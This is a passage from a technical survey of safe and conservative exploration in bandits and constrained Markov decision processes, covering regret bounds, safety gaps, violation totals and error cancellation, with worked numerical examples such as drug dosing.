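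The conservative constraint avoids this extreme because it lets the permitted loss grow with time. By the end of the run, the learner may have earned up to αμ₀T less than the default would have. Substituting this for B gives KT/(αμ₀T) = K/(αμ₀), the penalty in the lower bound of Wu and colleagues. They note that their result almost follows from Lattimore's, but theirs also covers a learner that knows the default's mean reward.

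### Extensions to shared features, changing states and preferences

In many applications, actions share features, so that showing one advertisement also provides information about similar ones. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, assume that the mean reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, with unknown weights. Their algorithm plays the most promising action only if the floor would hold for every set of weights that fits the data well enough, and otherwise follows the default. Its regret splits into two parts:

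$$R(T)\ \le\ \text{regret of the ordinary algorithm in exploratory rounds}\ +\ N_0\,\Delta_{\max},$$

where N₀ is the number of default rounds and Δ_max is the largest gap between the default and the best action in any round. They prove a limit on N₀ that doesn't depend on the horizon. The part of the regret due to caution therefore stops growing, while the other part grows roughly like √T.

If actions also change the state of the world, the floor becomes difficult to define. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider several definitions. Comparing the long-run average rewards of policies ignores the rewards the learner collects on the way to that average. Comparing the rewards received is too strict, because even the best policy can fall below the floor through bad luck. Comparing expected rewards over all possible runs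 of the learning algorithm would be reasonable, but the learner sees only one run and can't estimate that expectation well. They settle on the expected reward of the sequence of policies the learner actually chose.

Returning to the default is also less dependable in this setting. In a bandit problem, a default round always adds αμ₀ to the budget. Here, exploration may lead to a state that the default would never have reached, and where it may earn little. A learner must therefore be more careful before departing from the default. Garcelon and colleagues assume that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so no exploratory step can trap the learner permanently. Under that assumption, they prove regret bounds and conclude that the floor doesn't stop their algorithm from learning.

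Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, measured the cost of a floor when the learner shows a user two items and observes only which one the user prefers. They score each item by its probability of beating the best item available. The running total of the better item's score in each pair must stay above a fraction 1 − α of the default's total. Their algorithms pair the default with an item the learner needs more data on, since pairing the default with itself would be safe but provide no information. The mixed pair still satisfies the constraint because only the better item counts.

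The experiments used 50 simulated problems of 10,000 rounds for each setting. The safety ratio is the learner's running score divided by the default's, averaged over the 50 problems.

| | Linear model, α = 0.05 | General model, α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safety ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio, unconstrained learner | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Lowest ratio, conservative learner | 0.991 | 1.014 |
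| Conservative learner's regret, relative to unconstrained | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Always-default regret, relative to conservative | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

The unconstrained learners were below the floor for about the first 100 rounds in the linear problem and the first 190 in the general one. The conservative learners stayed well above it on average, and in the general problem they did better than the default from the start. So they didn't use all the loss they were allowed, and some of their extra regret may come from more caution than the constraint required. When the constraint was looser or there were fewer items, the conservative learner in the general model matched or beat the unconstrained one. Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms to settings that their proofs don't cover, so the proofs don't guarantee the safety observed in these experiments.

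Regret multiples such as 1.39 also depend on the length of the run, so they are hard to interpret when that length isn't reported. In the linear model, the theoretical penalty is a fixed amount added to regret that keeps growing, so the multiple should approach 1 in longer runs.

### When near-constant regret to the default is possible

Two algorithms from 2026 achieve almost constant regret to a safe comparator and regret of order √T to the best action, which is close to the combination that Lattimore ruled out. Each relies on an assumption under which exploration adds little or no regret.

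The first is COMPASS-Hedge (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026, *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*), which is designed for full information, meaning that the learner sees after each round what every action would have earned. An investor, for example, can look up a stock's return without buying it, so learning about an alternative involves no loss. COMPASS-Hedge mixes the safe comparator with an ordinary learning algorithm called Hedge, starting with very little weight on Hedge and increasing it only after the comparator has fallen far enough behind the best action.

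The learner's possible loss to the comparator roughly doubles with each phase, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. In each completed phase, the learner gains about as much as it risked losing. Before it risks losing 8, it has gained about 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, so its net loss stays near 1. With small corrections and restarts, the total regret to the comparator is at most of order log² T.

Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on S&P 500 stocks over 2,516 trading days from 2015 to 2024, with the index fund SPY as the safe comparator. One unit of regret corresponds to 20 percentage points of daily returns, summed without compounding. COMPASS-Hedge ended with a regret of about 0.15 to SPY, or three percentage points over ten years, while plain Hedge went above 1.0. Against NVIDIA, the best stock in hindsight, COMPASS-Hedge had a regret of about 20.0 to 20.5 and plain Hedge about 21.0 to 21.5. SPY's regret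 was in the same range as COMPASS-Hedge's. The test is therefore good evidence that the algorithm protects the investor relative to the index, but little evidence that it found the best stock.

The second algorithm, from *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), works in the ordinary bandit setting, without full information. It assumes that the safe comparator is a random mixture that plays every action with probability at least δ, so following the comparator produces data on every action and adds no regret relative to it. When results arrive without delay, the algorithm has constant regret relative to the comparator and regret of order √(T/δ) relative to the best action, up to logarithms. A matching lower bound shows that this can't be improved much. A comparator that explores less therefore leads to more regret relative to the best action, which doubles when δ is divided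 by four.

Measuring regret against the mixture also leaves out some of the reward lost to exploration. In the experiment there are 100 actions and δ is 0.001, so the comparator plays its most frequent action 90.1% of the time and the remaining 99 actions the other 9.9%. If those 99 each earned 0.5 less per round, the comparator would earn about 2,500 less over the 50,000 rounds than if it had always played its most frequent action. A learner that exactly matched the comparator would lose the same amount but have zero regret. The assumption suits a website that already shows every design to some visitors, but it excludes a hospital whose standard treatment never includes the new drug.

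The same paper criticizes the conservative constraint for allowing a loss that grows in proportion to time. This is a fair objection to the constraint alone, since a learner could give up 10% of the default's reward forever and still comply. But it doesn't apply to Conservative UCB when mean rewards are fixed, because the algorithm's regret to the best action, and therefore to the default, is then sublinear. In the experiment, Conservative UCB stayed closer to the best action than Prudent-Banker did, which Hu and colleagues attribute to Conservative UCB being given the best action in hindsight as its default.

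### Are two regrets enough to score caution?

These results suggest scoring a learner by two numbers, its regret against the best action and its regret against the default. On a single problem, the second number doesn't help compare learners, because changing the comparator shifts every learner's regret by the same constant, about 20 units in the stock market test. The two numbers are informative together when they come from different problems, one where a new action is better than the default and one where it is worse.

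Suppose a default earns 0.50 and a new action earns either 0.60 or 0.40, and assume that 100 plays are enough to tell which. Three learners play 1,000 rounds with a floor at 90% of the default's earnings:

| Learner | Regret if the new action earns 0.60 | Regret if it earns 0.40 | Largest shortfall below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays the default | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries the new action 100 times, then keeps the better one | 0 | 10 | 5 |
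| Plays the default 100 times first, then does the same | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The two regrets are enough to identify the learner that never explores. But the second learner does at least as well as the third on both, even though it is the only one that breaks the floor. If the new action is bad, the second learner has earned 40 after 100 rounds, when the floor is 45. It ends the run at 490, above the final floor of 450, so the breach can't be seen in its final regret. An evaluator who cares about the early rounds therefore needs the third column as well. When the new action is good, the third learner has 10 more units of regret than the second because it keeps to the floor throughout.

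None of the three columns measures harm. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the learner called Bold spent 80 rounds on an action whose risk was three times the limit. It would still satisfy the conservative constraint, even with α set to zero, because it earned more than the default in every round.

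## What does caution cost when the safety limit must be learned?

Each time Conservative UCB plays the default, it adds to a budget that it can use for exploration in later rounds. Many safety limits don't allow this. A patient who gets a toxic dose isn't helped by the mild doses that earlier patients received. A stage-wise constraint therefore requires the learner to stay within the limit in every round, with high probability, even though it doesn't know at the start which actions do so. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) describes the default's slack under such a constraint as an exploration budget for a single round, which the learner can't carry forward.

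The learner also needs a way to judge an action before trying it. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) points out that the problem has no solution if the actions are unrelated, because playing the default action then gives no information about the others. Most of the theory therefore assumes that an action's risk is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights, and that the learner can take diluted actions, such as half a dose.

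### How Safe-LUCB learns the safe set

Amani and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this problem, Safe-LUCB, in 2019. To see how it works, suppose a drug's dose can range from 0 to 1, its risk is the dose times an unknown slope of at most 1, and the risk limit is 0.10. The true slope is 0.25, so doses up to 0.40 are safe. The reward rises with the dose, so 0.40 is the best safe dose.

1. The learner finds the doses that would be safe even if the slope were 1. These are the doses up to 0.10.
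2. For a fixed number of rounds it picks doses at random from this range and observes the results.
3. It computes a confidence interval for the slope, say from 0.20 to 0.30.
4. It keeps only the doses that are safe for every slope in the interval. At a slope of 0.30, the highest is 0.33.
5. It plays the dose in this set with the highest optimistic reward, then returns to step 3 with the new observation.

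In Amani and colleagues' model, the learner never observes the risk. Risk and reward depend on the same unknown weights through a known formula, so the learner can work out the risk from the rewards it sees.

The dose is 0.33, but it could be 0.40 if the slope were known. This difference shrinks as the interval narrows.

### The regret of safety

The analysis of Safe-LUCB gives this price a term of its own. Let x* be the safe optimum, x_t the action played, μ the true mean reward and U_t the learner's optimistic estimate of it. In terms of rewards, the regret in one round of the second phase is

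$$\mu(x^*)-\mu(x_t)=\underbrace{\mu(x^*)-U_t(x_t)}_{\text{regret of safety}}+\underbrace{U_t(x_t)-\mu(x_t)}_{\text{ordinary learning}}.$$

The second part is how much the learner overestimated the action it played. Every optimistic algorithm has this part, and it shrinks with experience. The first part is never positive without a safety limit, because the safe optimum is among the available actions and its optimistic estimate is at least its true value. The learner plays an action whose estimate is at least as high. Under a safety limit, the safe optimum may lie outside the set the learner has certified as safe, and then the first part can be positive. Amani and colleagues call this first part the regret of safety.

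For example, suppose the safe optimum earns 0.70 but isn't yet certified as safe. The learner instead plays an action that it optimistically values at 0.60 but that earns 0.55. Its regret is 0.15, of which 0.10 (0.70 − 0.60) is regret of safety and 0.05 (0.60 − 0.55) is the ordinary regret of learning.

The regret of safety is the theory's closest thing to a direct measure of the cost of caution, but it leaves out the first phase, in which the learner restricts itself to weak actions to stay safe. It also depends on how optimistic the learner is. If the learner had valued its action at 0.75 instead of 0.60, the regret of safety would have been −0.05, even though the learner would have played the same action and lost the same reward.

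### When the rate is √T and when it is T^(2/3)

How fast total regret grows depends on the safety gap of the safe optimum, which is the distance between its risk and the limit. If this gap is positive and the learner knows it, a first phase of limited length is enough to certify the safe optimum for the rest of the run. The regret of safety is then zero or less, and total regret grows roughly like √T, as it would without a limit. The length of the first phase grows only logarithmically with the horizon but is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the phase about four times as long.

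If the gap is zero or unknown, the learner can't count on certifying the optimum. With a first phase of n rounds, the bound has three parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

$$n+\sqrt{T}+\frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The first part is the loss during the first phase, and the second is the loss from ordinary learning. The third is the regret of safety, which arises because the error in the certified set after n rounds is about 1/√n and the learner may lose that much in each later round. A longer first phase raises the first part and lowers the third. These two parts are equal at n = T^(2/3), which is also the order of the total. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Almost all of the larger figure comes from caution, split evenly between the first phase and the regret of safety.

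Safe-LUCB assumes a convex set of actions, meaning that every mixture of two available actions is also available. In such a set, the gap is zero whenever the limit excludes an action that would earn more. If the safe optimum had slack, the learner could mix in a little of the better action, stay within the limit and earn more than the optimum, which is a contradiction. When the limit does exclude a better action, positive gaps occur with separate actions, such as action B in the running example, whose risk is 0.02 below the limit.

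The T^(2/3) bound may overstate how much regret caution adds. The proof uses only the information about the safe set gathered in the first phase, because the learner's later choices depend on each other in ways that make their information hard to bound. In practice, the learner keeps learning about the safe set after that phase. Amani and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the gap while exploring and ends the first phase early if the gap seems large. In simulations with a positive gap, its regret was close to that of a learner that knew the gap from the start. Leaving out the first phase made regret much worse in one of their examples, so accepting low rewards early to enlarge the certified set can reduce total regret.

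### Mixing with a known safe action

Later algorithms reach √T regret without knowing the safe optimum's gap. They use a default action that the learner knows is below the risk limit. Pacchiano and colleagues call their approach optimistic-pessimistic because the learner uses the upper end of the confidence interval for both reward and risk, which is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about risk. If the learner can't certify that a promising action is safe on its own, it can still play a mixture of that action and the default.

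The price of doing so follows from a one-dimensional calculation. Let g be the default's safety gap and D the difference in reward between the safe optimum and the default. Suppose the safe optimum lies exactly at the limit α, and the learner's margin of error for its risk is w. In the worst case the learner's estimate is too high by w, and it adds another w to be safe, so it treats the risk as α + 2w. Let γ be the largest share of the safe optimum that it can include in the mixture. The default's risk is α − g, so

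$$(1-\gamma)(\alpha-g)+\gamma(\alpha+2w)=\alpha,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \gamma=\frac{g}{g+2w}.$$

The learner loses (1 − γ)D per round. The table compares a default with a risk of 0.02 and one with a risk of 0.08, assuming a limit of 0.10 and a safe optimum that earns 0.20 more than either default.

| Margin of error w | Share of optimum, g = 0.08 | Loss per round, g = 0.08 | Share of optimum, g = 0.02 | Loss per round, g = 0.02 |
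|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.100 | 20% | 0.160 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 0.040 | 50% | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 0.005 | 91% | 0.018 |

Both losses shrink toward zero as the learner gains experience, but the default with the smaller gap also slows the learning. Since the learner knows the default's risk exactly, its margin of error for the mixture is only u = γw. Substituting this gives

$$\text{loss per round}=(1-\gamma)D=\frac{2D}{g}\,u.$$

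A standard result for linear bandits shows that the sum of these margins over the actions played is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The total loss from caution is therefore at most about 2D/g times √T. The multiplier is 5 for the default with a gap of 0.08 and 20 for the one with a gap of 0.02, so two defaults that earn the same reward can lead to very different regret.

A real algorithm doesn't know D. Pacchiano and colleagues replace it with 1 − r₀, where r₀ is the default's mean reward and 1 is the highest reward possible. Their algorithm multiplies the width of its reward intervals by 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/g. With a default reward of 0.50, that is 13.5 for the larger gap and 51 for the smaller. The wider intervals raise the optimistic value of the certified actions enough to make up for the missing optimum. The regret bound is of order

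$$\left(1+\frac{1-r_0}{g}\right)k\sqrt{T},$$

where k is the number of features.

This method also shows why the regret of safety isn't a reliable score for comparing algorithms. The wider intervals are designed to keep that term at or below zero, so the whole loss is counted under ordinary learning. An evaluator who compared only the regret of safety would wrongly conclude that the optimistic-pessimistic algorithm loses nothing by being cautious.

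The improvement from T^(2/3) to √T comes partly from better information. Pacchiano and colleagues give the learner a noisy measurement of the risk after every round, which Safe-LUCB's learner doesn't get. They note that their result doesn't carry over directly to the earlier model, except in special cases.

They also consider a weaker limit, which applies only to the expected risk of a random choice. Mixing then means choosing the default with some probability, so the method works even when the actions are unrelated. For K actions, the regret is of order √(KT) times the same ratio (1 − r₀)/g. But the limit covers only the average risk of the draw, so a patient who draws the new drug still receives a full dose of it.

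### How often the learner plays the default

Another way to measure caution is to count the rounds in which the learner falls back on the default. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) does this for a setting where the expected reward in every round must be at least a set fraction of the default's. This limit on reward is easier to handle than a separate limit on risk because the best action always satisfies it, and the learner only has to find out that it does.

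Khezeli and Bitar showed that, over T rounds, their algorithm for this kind of limit plays the default at most about √T times. Moradipari and colleagues later proved a bound of order log T for their own algorithm. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of T is about 14.

The number is smaller because, in every default round, the algorithm adds a small random change to the default action that is certain not to violate the floor. This variation means each default round adds a roughly constant amount of information about all the features. The information needed to certify the best action grows only logarithmically with time, so the number of default rounds does too.

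The constant in the bound can be large, however, because it is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the fraction of reward that the learner may give up. If the learner may give up 20%, that factor is 625, and multiplying it by log T gives about 5,800 for a run of 10,000 rounds. In one simulation with a 20% allowance, the default earned 0.50 per round, the floor was 0.40 and the best action earned about 0.64. In its early, cautious rounds, the algorithm earned about 0.475 per round, which was well above the floor but about 0.165 below the best action.

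Playing the default in fewer rounds doesn't necessarily improve the rate at which regret grows. Both algorithms have total regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, because both still have to learn which action is best. In simulations by Moradipari and colleagues, however, the older algorithm's regret grew faster at the start, when it relied heavily on the default.

### More general models and limits on actual harm

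A straight-line model of risk is often too simple. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025, revised 2026), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, extend the optimistic-pessimistic approach to much more general functions. An earlier extension by Pacchiano and colleagues has a regret bound that depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can remain uncertain about a function as it chooses new inputs. The newer bound has no such term. It consists of an ordinary learning part and a safety part:

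$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \text{cost of learning the rewards}\ +\ \frac{\text{total uncertainty about risk}}{g}.$$

The total uncertainty is the width of the learner's risk estimate for each choice it makes, summed over all rounds. Both parts grow roughly like √T, and the division by g is the same as in the one-dimensional calculation. The result requires that any mixture of two possible risk functions also be a possible risk function. The paper shows that without this or some similar structure, sublinear regret isn't guaranteed even if the learner predicts all its past observations perfectly.

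These models limit the expected risk, so the harm in a single round can still exceed the limit. *Safety by Design* limits the harm that actually occurs. In its dosing model, a dose of zero is always harmless, so the default's safety gap equals the limit. The safety part of the regret bound is therefore inversely proportional to the limit. In tests with limits from 0.1 to 1.0, the algorithm exceeded the limit in about 0.02% of rounds. An algorithm that controlled only the expected harm exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, most often at the tightest limit.

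This extra protection barely affects the regret, because it restricts the comparator too. In the earlier dosing example, a margin of 0.25 for random variation held the comparator to 53% of the full effect. That margin corresponds to a noise level of about 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. Reducing that chance to 0.1% raises the margin to about 0.37 and lowers the effect the patient can receive to 46%, but the regret bound stays the same.

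### Is the extra regret avoidable?

An upper bound on regret describes one algorithm. To find out how much of the loss comes from the problem itself, one needs a lower bound that holds for every safe algorithm. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for some rewards and risks, regret must be at least of order

$$\max\left\{k\sqrt{T},\ \frac{1-r_0}{g^2}\right\}.$$

A rough calculation explains the second term. If an untried action could have a risk close to 1, the learner can give it a weight of only about g in a mixture, which scales its effect on the measured risk by about g as well. Detecting an effect that small takes about 1/g² rounds, or roughly 160 for a gap of 0.08 and 2,500 for a gap of 0.02. In each of those rounds, the learner may lose nearly the whole difference between the default and the best action. If the gap is as small as 1/√T, which is 0.001 over a million rounds, and the default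 earns at most half the maximum reward, no safe algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

The upper and lower bounds on regret are still far apart. With a gap of 0.02, a default reward of 0.50, a single feature and a million rounds, the upper bound is about 26,000 and the lower bound about 1,250, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the lower bound, safety adds a fixed amount of regret, which matters less in longer runs, as it did for Conservative UCB. In the upper bound, the safety term multiplies √T, so the added regret keeps growing. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) improved on earlier guarantees for some classes of problems, including well-separated ones, so part of the regret in earlier bounds came from the method.

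Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, give a more complete answer for a harder setting, in which actions change the state of the world and losses can change arbitrarily between episodes. The limit applies to the expected cost of each episode. They separate the default's safety gap g from the feasibility margin ρ, the largest slack that any strategy has. An earlier algorithm, S-OPS, keeps mixing with the original default and has regret of order √T/g. Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a strategy with more slack, staying safe throughout, and then uses that strategy as its default. Its regret is of order

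$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho}+\frac{1}{g\rho}.$$

The second term comes from the search. The learner needs about 1/ρ² trials to tell whether a strategy has a margin of ρ. While its estimate of the strategy's cost is still uncertain by about ρ, it can run the strategy only about once every ρ/g episodes. The search therefore takes about 1/ρ² × ρ/g = 1/(gρ) episodes.

Suppose the original default has a gap of 0.02, some other strategy has a margin of 0.08, and there are a million episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 50,000 for the original default and 12,500 + 625 = 13,125 for MA-OPS. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on the order of the MA-OPS bound in the worst case. By these bounds, nearly three quarters of the 50,000 comes from continuing to rely on a poor default and is avoidable, while the rest reflects the difficulty of the problem.

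Algorithms with similar guarantees can also perform very differently in practice. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP, an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm with regret of order √T and no violations. It kept choosing the default policy for long stretches, and its regret grew linearly for much of that time. Their own algorithm, DOPE, is also optimistic about how actions change the state, which encourages it to explore. Its regret bound has the same dependence on T and on the default's safety gap, and it also has no violations, but its regret was much lower in their simulations. At least on those problems, OptPess-LP could have used the default less without losing its safety guarantee.

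Better measurement can't remove all of the cost. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, study a learner that can query a quantum simulation of the system, which lets it estimate averages with far fewer queries. Its regret then grows only like a power of log T instead of √T. But even if the learner knows its default's safety gap exactly, there are problems on which it must, with probability at least one half, lose an amount of order

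$$D\times\min\{T,\,1/g\}.$$

With a reward difference of 0.20, that is about 2.5 for a gap of 0.08 and 10 for a gap of 0.02. The ordinary loss of reward from learning nearly disappears, but the loss from starting with a default close to the limit remains.

Lower bounds like these show that the loss is unavoidable in at least one problem, which may not be the one an operator has. In a simulation, an evaluator can rerun the same learner with the true safe set revealed and measure how much its regret drops. That drop is the total loss from not knowing the limit, both avoidable and unavoidable. To separate the two, the evaluator has to compare the learner with the Bayes-optimal strategy, or at least with a second algorithm that obeys the same limit and has lower regret.

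## What do violation counts show, and what can they hide?

The algorithms that mix new actions with a known default stay within the limit in every round, so only their lost reward remains to be measured. Many other learners sometimes exceed the limit, and an evaluator has to decide how to add up the violations. The choice matters for Bold, which plays the unsafe action C in 80 of its 1,000 rounds. Each play of C exceeds the limit of 0.10 by 0.20, for a total of 16 units of excess risk. Each of Bold's 920 plays of B is 0.02 below the limit, for a total of 18.4 units of slack.

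| Measure | Default | Careful | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed violation total | −80 | −32 | −2.4 |
| Positive-part violation total | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Unsafe-round count | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The signed total is a learner's expected harms minus the 100 expected from a learner exactly at the limit. Bold's total is negative, so Bold passes by this measure. The signed total is a sound check on the overall number of harms, but it can't be used to tell whether any one patient faced too much risk.

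The same offsetting happens with reward. Each of Bold's plays of C has a regret of −0.20 against B, and such negative regret can hide rounds in which a learner earned too little. Consider a fourth learner, Erratic, which plays A 125 times, B 750 times and C 125 times. Compared with always playing B, it earns 25 units less in the A rounds and 25 more in the C rounds, so its regret against B is zero. Its C rounds add 25 units of excess risk, and its A and B rounds have 10 + 15 = 25 units of slack, so its signed violation total is also zero. Both scores would stay at zero if Erratic kept these proportions forever, even though it breaks the limit in an eighth of its rounds and earns too little in another eighth.

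Taking the positive part of each round's term removes both effects. The violation total becomes 25, and so does the regret, which is now

$$R_+(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{0,\ \mu(c)-\mu(a_t)\}.$$

Both figures grow in proportion to the length of the run. Researchers call the offsetting "error cancellation". They call a total weak if it allows error cancellation and strong if it doesn't.

### When offsetting is legitimate

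Suppose a company may spend $12,000 a year on advertising, and it spends $1,500 a month for six months and $500 a month for the other six. Relative to $1,000 a month, its signed total is zero and its positive-part total is $3,000. The signed total is the right measure here because the company spent exactly its budget and the uneven timing did no harm. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, accept such offsetting for resource use but not where safety is at stake.

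The difference is whether slack in one round repairs the damage from another. Money that the company saves in April can pay for its overspending in March. Chen and colleagues point out that alternating ineffective placebos with effective but harmful doses does no good in a clinical trial, because different patients receive them. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives two more examples. Repeated violations in a power grid add to the mechanical or thermal stress on equipment, and a few severe breaches under automated anesthesia may cause irreversible harm. The positive-part total suits the power grid well because stress builds up with each breach, but it suits anesthesia less well because one severe breach may do more damage than many mild ones with the same total.

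### Violations in constrained Markov decision processes

Much of the work on offsetting concerns constrained Markov decision processes, where a learner goes through a series of fixed-length episodes. At each step it observes the current state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and a cost and affects the next state. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Let V_r(π) and V_c(π) be the expected total reward and expected total cost of policy π over one episode. The learner looks for the policy with the highest V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ α, without knowing the rewards, the costs or how actions change the state.

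Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, defined both kinds of total for this model. If the learner uses policy π_t in episode t, the two violation totals are

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_c(\pi_t)-\alpha\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{0,\ V_c(\pi_t)-\alpha\}.$$

An upper bound on the positive-part total is also an upper bound on the signed total, but the reverse doesn't hold.

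Efroni and colleagues analyzed four algorithms. Two of them, including one called OptCMDP, solve a linear program in every episode to find the best policy that might satisfy the limit. Their positive-part regret and positive-part violation are both of order √T. The other two algorithms handle the limit with a penalty whose weight they adjust as they learn, which takes less computation. For these, the researchers could bound only the signed totals. They left open whether a penalty-based method could do better. The question matters in practice because, according to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, most modern safe reinforcement learning algorithms use such penalties.

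### Why price-based learners oscillate

A learner with an adjustable penalty weight λ chooses the policy with the highest reward minus λ times the risk. It raises λ after an episode over the risk limit and lowers it after an episode under the limit. This can go wrong even if the learner knows every reward and risk exactly.

In the running example, C is worth 0.90 − 0.30λ to such a learner and B is worth 0.70 − 0.08λ, where λ is the penalty weight on risk. C is better while λ is below 0.20/0.22, or about 0.91. Suppose λ changes after each round by a small step size η times the excess over the risk limit of 0.10. Playing C then raises λ by 0.20η, and playing B lowers it by 0.02η. Once λ reaches 0.91, the learner plays B about ten times for every play of C, indefinitely. Its average risk is (0.30 + 10 × 0.08)/11 = 0.10, exactly the limit, so the signed total stops growing. The positive-part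 total keeps growing by about 18 units every 1,000 rounds. A smaller step size makes λ swing more slowly but doesn't change the proportion of unsafe rounds.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* includes simulations of this behavior on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The ordinary primal-dual learner kept breaking the limit, while a modified version with damped swings settled down. The ordinary learner had better signed totals, but the modified one had better positive-part totals.

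The swings also matter after training. The average of the ordinary learner's policies approaches the best permitted one, but as Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, an operator usually deploys a single policy. If training stops when the learner is playing C, the operator deploys C.

### Bounds without offsetting

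*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) partly answers the open question. Its algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, adds a squared penalty that keeps the learner from swinging around the optimum. The algorithm's positive-part regret and violation are both of order √T. However, before it starts, the learner must know a policy with some slack and how much slack that policy has. It uses the policy for an initial phase whose length is inversely proportional to the square of the slack when the slack is small. In the paper's example of a race car that must stay on the track, the known policy could be to drive very slowly.

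*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) removed the need for a known safe policy and kept the computation light. Its algorithm rewards the learner for keeping some randomness in its policy and pulls the penalty weight on violations toward zero at every step, which damps the swings. The bound on both positive-part totals is of order T^0.93, which is barely sublinear. Under this bound, halving the average violation per episode would take a run about 20,000 times as long. In the simulations, the algorithm did better than the bound suggests, with settings the theory doesn't cover.

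The exponent determines how tightly the bound limits the number of unsafe episodes. If the positive-part total is at most V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. Bold meets this bound exactly, since 16/0.20 = 80. Over a million episodes, and ignoring constants, a √T bound allows at most 10,000 episodes with an excess of 0.10 or more, or 1% of the run. The T^0.93 bound allows 3.8 million, more than the whole run, so it doesn't limit the number of such episodes.

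Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached √T on both totals with CPD-PO, an efficient algorithm that uses a penalty multiplier. The multiplier is zero if the current policy might satisfy the limit according to optimistic estimates, and (L + 1)/ρ if it doesn't, where L is the number of steps per episode and ρ is the feasibility margin, which the learner must know. Slack from earlier episodes therefore can't lower the multiplier. In the running example, L is 1 and ρ is the default's margin of 0.08, so the higher value is 25. Once the learner has enough data to rule out C, each play of C is worth 0.90 − 25 × 0.20 = −4.10, while B is still worth 0.70.

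FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, goes further and keeps the positive-part violation constant apart from logarithmic factors. It aims for a stricter limit than the real one and narrows the margin between them as its estimates improve. Earlier algorithms used such a margin to control the signed total, where the margins only had to cover the errors in total. With positive parts, a margin left over in one episode can't make up for an error in another. The margin must therefore shrink no faster than the errors do, and the learner gives up reward while the margin remains.

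| Algorithm | Positive-part regret | Positive-part violation | Regret over a million episodes, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | √T | √T | 1,000 |
| OptAug-CMDP (2023) | √T | √T | 1,000 |
| Regularized primal-dual (2024) | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | about 380,000 |
| CPD-PO (2024) | √T | √T | 1,000 |
| FlexDOME (2026) | T^(5/6) | almost constant | 100,000 |

Comparing CPD-PO with FlexDOME overstates how much caution adds to regret. The comparison suggests that keeping violation near-constant multiplies regret by 100 over a million episodes, but FlexDOME also guarantees that its individual policies approach the optimum, which CPD-PO doesn't. Zuo and colleagues chose their margins to give the best balance within their own framework, and they don't prove that every algorithm must incur as much regret.

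Guarantees for individual policies have improved quickly. The 2024 analysis of the regularized method guaranteed a final policy within ε of the optimum in both reward and cost after on the order of 1/ε¹⁴ episodes. Tran and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε⁶. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 would then take a million episodes instead of 100 trillion. All these results assume that costs are drawn from a fixed distribution rather than chosen by an adversary.

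### How much negative regret can hide

The positive-part regret is harder to bound than ordinary regret because the learner gets no credit for rounds in which it earns more than the comparator. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB*, Pandit and colleagues show that the amount of credit withheld depends on the violation total. Their setting is the contextual bandit, where the learner sees some information about the situation, such as a patient's age, before each choice. The comparator is the best policy whose expected cost is within the limit.

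A policy can earn more than this comparator only by exceeding the limit. The extra earnings are at most λ* times the excess, where λ* is the price of cost at which the comparator is optimal. This price is never higher than 1/ρ. Adding up the rounds gives

$$R_+(T)\ \le\ R(T)+\frac{\text{positive-part violation total}}{\rho}.$$

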